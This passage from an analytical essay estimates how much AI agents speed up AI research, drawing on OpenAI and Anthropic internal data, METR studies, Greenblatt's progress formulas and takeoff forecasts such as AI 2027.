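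Spending has similar problems. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the recent growth in agent use at list prices. The jump from $600 to $2,400 in two months fits that pace, but it doesn't mean that researchers became four times as productive. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI says spending can also rise when people switch to more expensive models, or when the models or the software around them change.

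Researchers at OpenAI are also writing code faster and running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. OpenAI describes its counts of code and experiments as easy to gather but hard to interpret.

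There is better evidence that agents have taken over some technical support. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working, and attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding them and now spends the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't think the questions moved to another channel staffed by people. Somebody previously had to do this work, so it isn't a Cadillac task.

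A survey question in the November report comes closer to measuring value. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents are as useful as 1.67 times as many staff. That is a parallel speedup in Redwood's terms, and is much closer to Kwa's estimates than to the counts of tokens or running time. But the choice was hypothetical, and the answer has the usual problems of self-reports.

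### How often agents finish the task

Success rates are a better measure of quality than running time, but someone or something has to judge success. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify what happened in each session. Tasks were grouped by the estimated time a person would need to do them. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate a lot. If 30 out of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

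The time estimates could also be too long, as AI estimates seemed to be in METR's study of its own staff. If so, some tasks in the two-to-four-hour group would take a person only an hour or two, and the agents' success would be less impressive than it looks.

The November report used the same updated method for March and October, so a change of method doesn't explain the doubling from 23% to 46%. A change in what researchers delegate could explain part of it, as OpenAI acknowledges. For example, agents that complete 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones would go from a 23% success rate to 46% without improving, if easy tasks rose from 26% to 72% of what researchers delegate. Grouping tasks by length doesn't prevent this, because two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. EconoTimes reports that between August and mid-October, agents succeeded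 without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

The bias can also go the other way. Researchers who see agents succeed may give them harder work, which holds the success rate down while the agents get better. OpenAI's data show that people delegated more long and high-level tasks over the course of 2026. The trend in the success rate could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from the change in tasks by running old and new models on the same sample of tasks.

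Converting the success rates into a labor speedup requires the same assumptions about repair as GDPval did. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, briefing and checking take 30 minutes, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. The speedup is 1.07 at the March rate and 1.4 at the October rate. These estimates are probably too low, because many of the tasks that agents don't finish alone need only a little help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If half of the October failures needed only a 30-minute intervention, the speedup would be 2.1.

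Anthropic's comparable measure is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which The Rundown AI puts at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading if it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index weights tasks by human working time, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. If people no longer had to spend any time on that 26%, and AI didn't help with the rest, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35. Both assumptions are unrealistic, with the first making the estimate too high and the second making it too low.

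OpenAI's researchers still complain about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgment. In interviews, they said that people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's Codex agent helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas. A shift toward agents contributing more of the ideas would largely not show up in counts of code and running time, since a good idea may take very few tokens to write down.

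### Pricing an improvement instead of counting output

Another option is to measure an improvement directly and estimate how much human labor would have achieved the same. METR does this with the expenditure horizon, a measure it proposed in July 2026. It is the budget at which an agent and a person working on the same problem achieve equal improvements. The agent improves the result more on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The agent's budget covers its tokens and the computing power for its experiments.

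METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The rules fix the hardware and set a target for how well the finished model must predict text. Contributors can change almost anything else, and between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Quality adjustment is mostly built in, because a faster method doesn't count if its model misses that target.

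To estimate the cost of progress made by humans, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. These had taken about 140 hours and reduced training time by 9.8% in total, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every contribution. The model's estimates were lower than the hours the contributors reported, and correcting for this gave about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

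The true figure is probably higher than 16 hours, which leaves out the research papers that inspired some of the contributions and the time spent thinking about ideas in general. One contributor estimated that thinking at about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours for each of their 18 records, which is more than the average time the two reported for an improvement.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record from March 2026. The agents' apparent progress was often only random variation in training times. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to find improvements, but their final versions showed no gain when METR reran them, so their expenditure horizon is zero. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

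Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, at $3,300, which pays for 22 hours of human work and an improvement of 1.3%. After that it made little further progress. With the full $10,000, it was still at about 1.5%, while people would have reached 4% at METR's estimated rate. The horizon depends heavily on that rate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
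|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The harder an improvement is for people to make, the more an agent that finds it is worth. The agents' costs matter less because their progress levels off, so making them cheaper wouldn't change the horizon much. Experiments made up 70–90% of their spending, and METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of it.

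Even with a fixed target, some of the improvements weren't good enough to use. The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these account for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The horizons in the table still include the gains from the ideas he would reject. One of these was to stop training as soon as the model first reached the target, which is too fragile to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs." GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants for its 1% improvement, so a count of experiments would have made it look extremely productive.

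METR concludes that agents working alone had little effect on NanoGPT progress. The horizons are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labor that METR estimates had gone into the contest. But METR didn't test people working with agents, which is how most AI research is done, and a combined team might do much better than either alone. The models in the test are also no longer the best available. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting record, which probably left fewer easy improvements and shortened the horizons. Training on this contest would have lengthened them, but METR doesn't know whether any of the developers did that.

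The method also works only for problems where a single number measures success, progress is fairly steady and results are easy to check. NanoGPT meets those conditions unusually well. It resembles the early training of large models, and at least one technique invented for it is now widely used, but it runs at a far smaller scale. No single number measures success at choosing what to research. Even for problems like NanoGPT, the horizon may eventually stop existing, because it exists only if people overtake the agent at some budget. If agents become the better value at every budget, METR suggests reporting how much it costs them to achieve a 1% improvement, as it now does for people.

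## From faster researchers to faster AI progress

If AI makes a company's researchers 2.5 times as productive, its models won't improve 2.5 times as fast. The compute available for experiments limits how much the added productivity can speed up progress. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year, and faster researchers don't change that. How far the AI progress multiplier falls below the labor speedup depends mainly on one exponent, whose value is so far only a guess.

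### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple formula for algorithmic progress, which means better ways of designing and training models:

> algorithmic speedup = (labor speedup)<sup>0.55</sup> × (increase in experiment compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

The exponents on labor and compute add up to 1, so researchers who worked ten times as fast with ten times the compute would make progress ten times as fast. Kwa's note for METR applies the formula to the labor speedup of 2.83 estimated from Anthropic's code output. With no extra compute, AI progress would speed up by a factor of 2.83<sup>0.55</sup>, or 1.77. Doubling the rate of progress would take a labor speedup of 3.5.

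Kwa compares these figures with Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of overall progress, but Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithms. Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which gives a second formula:

> AI progress multiplier = ⅔ × algorithmic speedup + ⅓

With this step included, a labor speedup of 2.83 makes AI progress only 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its pace requires a labor speedup of 5.3.

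Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labor | AI progress multiplier at a labor speedup of 2.83 | Labor speedup that doubles algorithmic progress | Labor speedup that doubles AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Quality adjustment still matters after the labor speedup is converted into a progress multiplier. Correcting Anthropic's code output for both padding and low-value code lowered the estimated labor speedup from 2.83 to 1.55. At an exponent of 0.55, that lowers the progress multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2.

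Compute is growing too, threefold a year according to Kwa. By Greenblatt's formula, that growth raises research effort by a factor of 1.6 a year even if nobody works faster. If compute grew eightfold in two years while the labor speedup reached 3.5, the formula would give a factor of 5.1. Kwa describes this as progress 5.1 times as fast, but that seems too high because the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and AI companies needed fast-growing compute to keep up their old pace.

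### Ten times faster or ten times the staff

The labor term in Greenblatt's formula is serial speed, as if everyone did everything faster. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use three imaginary companies to show how much speed matters:

| Company | Working time | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 50 times less than NormalCorp | A fifth as many, none above the median |
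| NormalCorp | Like a future leading AI company | Like a future leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 times more than NormalCorp | 50 times as many, all world-class |

SlowCorp gets about one week for each year that NormalCorp has, but can use the same total compute in that week. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also speed up algorithmic progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who expects much faster researchers to make little difference has to either explain why much slower researchers would slow progress so much or deny that they would.

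Extra staff can't fully replace speed, because research happens partly in sequence. Suppose a project has 20 experiments, each takes a day to plan and code, and each depends on the result of the one before. One researcher needs 20 working days, and ten researchers may need nearly as many. A researcher who is ten times as fast needs two days, plus the time the experiments take to run.

Economists often represent this loss by raising the number of workers to a power below 1. In the discussion of the post, one participant uses an exponent of 0.4, which they describe as about the harshest they have heard of. At that exponent, ten times the staff would make research only 2.5 times as fast, and matching researchers who are ten times as fast would take 316 times the staff. Cotra also distinguishes faster researchers from more researchers, comparing a tenfold speedup to a "time warp bubble" in which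 researchers get ten days for every day outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much through hiring, no matter how many people it added.

One objection is that SlowCorp would do badly partly because it inherits habits that suit NormalCorp. A company used to slow staff and plenty of compute would have automated more of its experiments and arranged its training runs to finish within a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower, which would weaken the argument for a tenfold gain at AutomatedCorp. Large numbers of AI researchers might also keep making the same discoveries. The comparison is useful for exposing inconsistent intuitions, but it can't provide a reliable estimate.

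### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure AI progress directly. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't try the models.

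METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
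| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

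The unreleased models matter a lot to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results from the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Newer internal models make a lasting change more likely, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

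Using this and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

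Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. If the correct growth figure is 1.4 rather than 1.9, the multiplier is only 1.3.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to redact private information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

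METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free tokens that it used mostly for data analysis. It says it could lose future access to companies if it criticizes redactions. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The public evidence supports some acceleration, but readers who accept "about twice" are relying partly on METR's judgment.

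### What a benchmark index leaves out

A benchmark index avoids many of the problems with measuring researchers' output, because nobody has to decide how much a line of code or an extra dashboard is worth. If Anthropic's staff write verbose code or run experiments that lead nowhere, the next model's scores don't rise. If a reviewer misses an error that makes the model worse, its scores fall.

But someone still has to decide how much progress a higher score represents. Going from 40% to 50% on one test may be a much smaller advance than going from 80% to 90% on another, and the index has to put both on a common scale. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from a choice of this kind, so it in effect reflects a disagreement about how to adjust for quality.

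The index also favors work that is easy to grade. A model can improve faster at solving problems with known answers than at deciding which experiment to run or whether a surprising result matters. Developers can train models directly on tasks they can grade automatically, so models may well improve fastest at those tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares index-based predictions with data from real work inside AI companies. It converts index scores into time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

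A gap of this size doesn't by itself contradict METR's result, which concerns the rate of improvement. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter, they would still double just as often. Naam's more relevant finding is that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, because progress on real work was slower than extrapolated. A change in what researchers delegate could explain part of that growth, but the growth is still a good reason not to assume that twofold progress on benchmarks means twofold progress on research.

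Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, meaning that models already solve almost every task in them. These benchmarks can't measure much further improvement, which could hide some of the acceleration. Few unsolved tasks remain, so the estimate depends more on how the index treats them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

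In April 2026, Anthropic said it was well short of doubling the pace of AI progress. It estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it was seeing. Its staff had reported a 4x gain, which seems to imply that a 40x gain would be needed. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this and thinks a labor speedup of about 5x would be enough.

The disagreement may come from the exponent or from the survey. In Greenblatt's formulas, 40 is correct only if the exponent on labor is about 0.25, below the range Greenblatt finds plausible. But if the true labor speedup was only 1.55, as Greenblatt guessed at the time, ten times that is 15.5 and the exponent would be 0.33. Anthropic's claim is easier to defend if the 4 did not measure serial speed.

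By August, Anthropic's position had changed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

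In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the policy and METR's report show that Anthropic has already met it.

The answer depends partly on how to read the two conditions. If AI must account for the whole doubling, METR's main estimate falls short, since AI's share gives a multiplier of about 1.7. If overall progress must double and AI only has to be the main reason, a total multiplier of about 2 is enough. The baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with the average rate over 19 months, but the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above that average, METR's multiplier of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

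Cotra's reading seems reasonable, especially because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects. But the published figures can't settle the matter, and small differences in accounting determine whether they are above or below 2.

### Cotra's reverse calculation

Cotra starts with METR's twofold progress and works backward to the labor speedup that must have produced it. Unlike surveys and counts of code, this calculation already excludes time that researchers waste on bad output or unimportant tasks, because that time doesn't improve the models.

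The first step removes the contribution of training compute, which AI didn't speed up. If algorithms normally provide a share *s* of progress, then:

> algorithmic speedup = 1 + (AI progress multiplier − 1) ÷ s

For a doubling, this gives 2.5 if algorithms provide two thirds of progress and 3 if they provide half. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and how much of it AI caused. This step holds up fairly well, since using 1.72, which counts only the 80% of METR's main estimate attributed to AI, gives 2.1 to 2.4, toward the lower end of Cotra's range.

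The second step converts the algorithmic speedup into a labor speedup. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important, which means an exponent of 0.5 on labor. The labor speedup is then the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up that pace takes more and more effort. Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to supply that effort, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, the labor speedup has to be about 10.

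An example shows why 10 is plausible. Suppose research effort had to grow by a factor of 1.6 a year to keep algorithmic progress steady. Doubling the pace takes twice the effort at first. Over a year at the doubled pace, effort has to grow by 1.6 × 1.6 instead of 1.6, so AI must by then multiply effort by 2 × 1.6, or 3.2. With an exponent of 0.5, the required labor speedup is 3.2 squared, or about 10. After half a year, the required labor speedup would be 6.4.

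The exponent matters more than anything else in the calculation, because it affects both the second step and the third:

| Exponent on labor | Labor speedup to double algorithmic progress | To triple it | To keep it doubled for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 39 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The estimated labor speedup also depends on the starting figure for index growth. With Greenblatt's constants, an 80% share for AI and no third step, index growth of 1.9 implies a labor speedup of 3.8. Growth of 1.4 implies 2.0, and growth of 2.9 implies 8.7.

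The agreement between Cotra's estimate of 10 and the staff's own 12 is weak support, because a different exponent could have produced 5 or 48. The calculation does make a labor speedup below 2 hard to reconcile with METR's main estimate. A speedup that low is still possible if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, or if factors other than AI caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

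### Whether compute will hold research back

Greenblatt's formula assumes that faster researchers can always make more progress with the same compute, although each further increase in speed helps less. Critics argue that, with fixed compute, more speed will eventually stop adding progress. If every idea needs an experiment and the chips are busy, researchers who think a thousand times faster will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

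The critics think the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is below 1, while Greenblatt's formula sets it at 1. At an elasticity of about 0.7, with labor and compute equally important, even infinitely fast researchers could make algorithmic progress only 5.7 times faster.

A compute bottleneck like this would slow future progress, but if METR's estimate is right, it would also mean that AI is helping researchers more today than Cotra thinks. At the same elasticity, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes a labor speedup of 5.2 to 22, instead of 4 to 9.

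AI researchers disagree about how much the bottleneck limits progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five people who had worked at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each thought 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the cognitive labor. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. They thought overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast.

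That range doesn't narrow down the exponent much. If the harsh penalty for parallel work applies, 30 copies are worth about a fourfold increase in speed, and the scenario amounts to a labor speedup of about 120. Progress 2 to 20 times as fast then corresponds to exponents from about 0.2 to 0.7.

The strongest evidence against a hard limit is historical. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while the number of researchers grew far less. If compute and labor were poor enough substitutes to create such a limit, labor should have become the scarce input long ago, and speeding it up now should help enormously. Companies should also have lost interest in buying more compute, but they haven't.

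Critics can answer by counting experiments instead of raw compute. Training runs for leading models have also grown enormously. If each experiment is, say, 1% of the size of the leading training runs of its time, a company today may not be able to run many more than it could a decade ago. On this view, large experiments are still scarce, and the history is consistent with a bottleneck.

The speedup then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some people Forethought interviewed thought AI could get much more out of the same compute by catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early and choosing better experiments. Small experiments often take longer to code than to run, so faster coding would allow many more of them. But some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved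 GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a test on a small model could have led researchers to drop a good idea.

Data from inside a company could show whether compute is already limiting faster researchers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This finding is more relevant than interviews from 2024, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR could examine experiment compute.

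## How takeoff models use the speedup

Takeoff models project today's speedup forward to AI that does all the coding in AI research, and then to AI that does all the research. Every such model needs a standard for when AI work is good enough to replace a person's and a way to convert many fast copies of an AI into an amount of human labor, and quality matters to both.

### Counting automated tasks

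Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both divide AI research into many tasks. They estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate 20% of the tasks, and how much more it needs to automate all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a better algorithm counts the same as a larger training run. The share of tasks automated, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers together determine the research input. A growth equation turns that input into better software, with each improvement harder to find than the last.

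In these models, quality is mainly a yes-or-no condition on each task. Under a stricter standard, a task counts as automated later, at a higher level of effective compute.

Davidson's model originally predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people in all areas, in 2040. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move this prediction to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE's median settings give 2034. Davidson's model and GATE both estimate the compute needed for AGI by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project prefers to extrapolate from what AI can already do.

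### Matching the best coder

The group's best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from automating code to superintelligence within one year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the estimates behind it. It defines a superhuman coder by quality, speed and number. With 5% of its compute, a company must be able to run 30 agents for each of its human researchers. Each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

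The 30x speedup is based on time per completed task, so an agent that writes 270 times as fast as a person but needs many attempts is rated only on how long it takes to reach a finished result. The definition doesn't count the time people spend checking that result. Thirty agents at 30 times the speed do as much coding as 900 top coders, far more than one researcher could read. The forecast therefore holds only if most of that code is safe to use without human review.

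Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but algorithmic progress only 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Under Amdahl's law, coding 100 times faster makes the whole process 5 times faster only if coding previously took up 81% of the time. If it took up half, the process would be about twice as fast. The fivefold estimate depends on companies reorganizing their research around much faster coding, for example by changing how they divide their compute among projects.

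| Milestone | Multiplier on algorithmic progress | Median time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The forecast gives a 15% chance that the superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, and the 4 years apply only if it isn't. A simulation then shortens the human-only times by a multiplier that rises from one milestone to the next. These inputs are very uncertain. The multiplier of 25 comes mostly from surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios, and the 80% interval around the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

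For AIs better than the best human, the forecast measures quality by the gaps between people. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best researcher is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's labor were worth ten times the median researcher's, the AI's would be worth a hundred times the best researcher's.

### Preferring AI to the staff

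The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's newer model is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model does not set a fixed number of copies or speed.

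The standard is the total value of the work, so AI doesn't have to match people on every task, and quantity can make up for quality where possible. For example, a company might choose a huge number of fast agents over its engineers even if the agents' code were somewhat worse.

The model's next stage adds research taste, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, and better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Once compute limits the number of experiments, further gains in coding matter less and less, so most of the later acceleration has to come from taste. In this model, a Superhuman AI Researcher has the taste of the top human researcher.

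Some of the model's settings come from data, and the rest are guesses. The data is better for coding than for research taste because coding is easier to grade.

### Greenblatt's exchange rates

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt estimates the gains from better software once AI has fully automated AI research, meaning that removing all but five or ten of the people would slow progress by less than 5%. Greenblatt guesses that a company could then run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Multiplying copies by speed gives the labor of a million researchers.

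The factor of 50 comes from multiplying four smaller factors: 5 for the AI's direct speed, 3 for working around the clock without getting tired, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for switching between slower and faster models or varying the compute per problem. The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounds down to 50.

Every tenfold increase in effective compute gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in skill. Greenblatt describes the skill gain either as a twentyfold improvement in rank, like going from the 2,000th-best engineer to the 100th-best, or as about 1.2 standard deviations among people in the same profession. Greenblatt thinks the standard-deviation measure works better above the human range.

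| | At full automation | After a millionfold increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed relative to a person | 50 | 200 |
| Copies × speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Skill | About the tenth-best AI researcher | About 6 standard deviations above the best people |

Quality and speed each have their own row because more copies can't necessarily replace either. For example, a billion workers who all miss the same idea may be no better than one of them.

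Greenblatt calls the estimates more speculative than usual. The figure for skill relies partly on exams, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Exam answers are easy to grade, and the same increase in compute might improve the judgment needed for research less than it improves exam scores.

### How a time horizon is measured

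*AI 2027* dated the superhuman coder partly by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, a method that *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* describes. The newer model first dated the Automated Coder in a similar way. Both dates therefore depend on METR's decisions about how to measure human time and what counts as success.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and a program grades the results. METR then fits a curve of each agent's success against human completion time and finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

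The people METR pays are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who does such work every day, which lengthens the time horizon. Automatic grading probably lengthens it too, because agents do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. People can use an AI like this well if they can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

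Kwa, who helped write the original time horizon paper, lists further limits in a note for METR. The measurements are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Some work is worth delegating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

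Kwa also warns that converting a horizon into a speedup requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI automates. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in human times could plausibly make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. However, equal percentage increases in the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI,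 so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### METR's results from November 2026

METR has since added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can check. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing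 evaluations, and models from a year earlier as clearly below it.

Designing an evaluation is much closer to research taste than fixing a bug. METR has no comparable trend line for such work, so forecasters who need a growth rate for taste have to infer it from something else. One METR researcher expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain hard to establish.

### What a stricter standard does to the date

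If horizons grow exponentially, a constant adjustment for quality delays a forecast by a fixed amount:

> delay = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(factor by which the horizon shrinks)

The table below uses a doubling time of four months, Kokotajlo's estimate from April 2026. The factor of 6 comes from the METR study in which project maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests.

| Change | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
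|---|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% longer | 1–2 months earlier |
| A systematic error in human times (ErnestScribbler) | 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months either way |
| Requiring maintainers' approval instead of passing tests | About 6 times shorter | 10–11 months later |
| Using OpenAI's internal work instead of the benchmark trend (Naam) | 133 times shorter | 28 months later |

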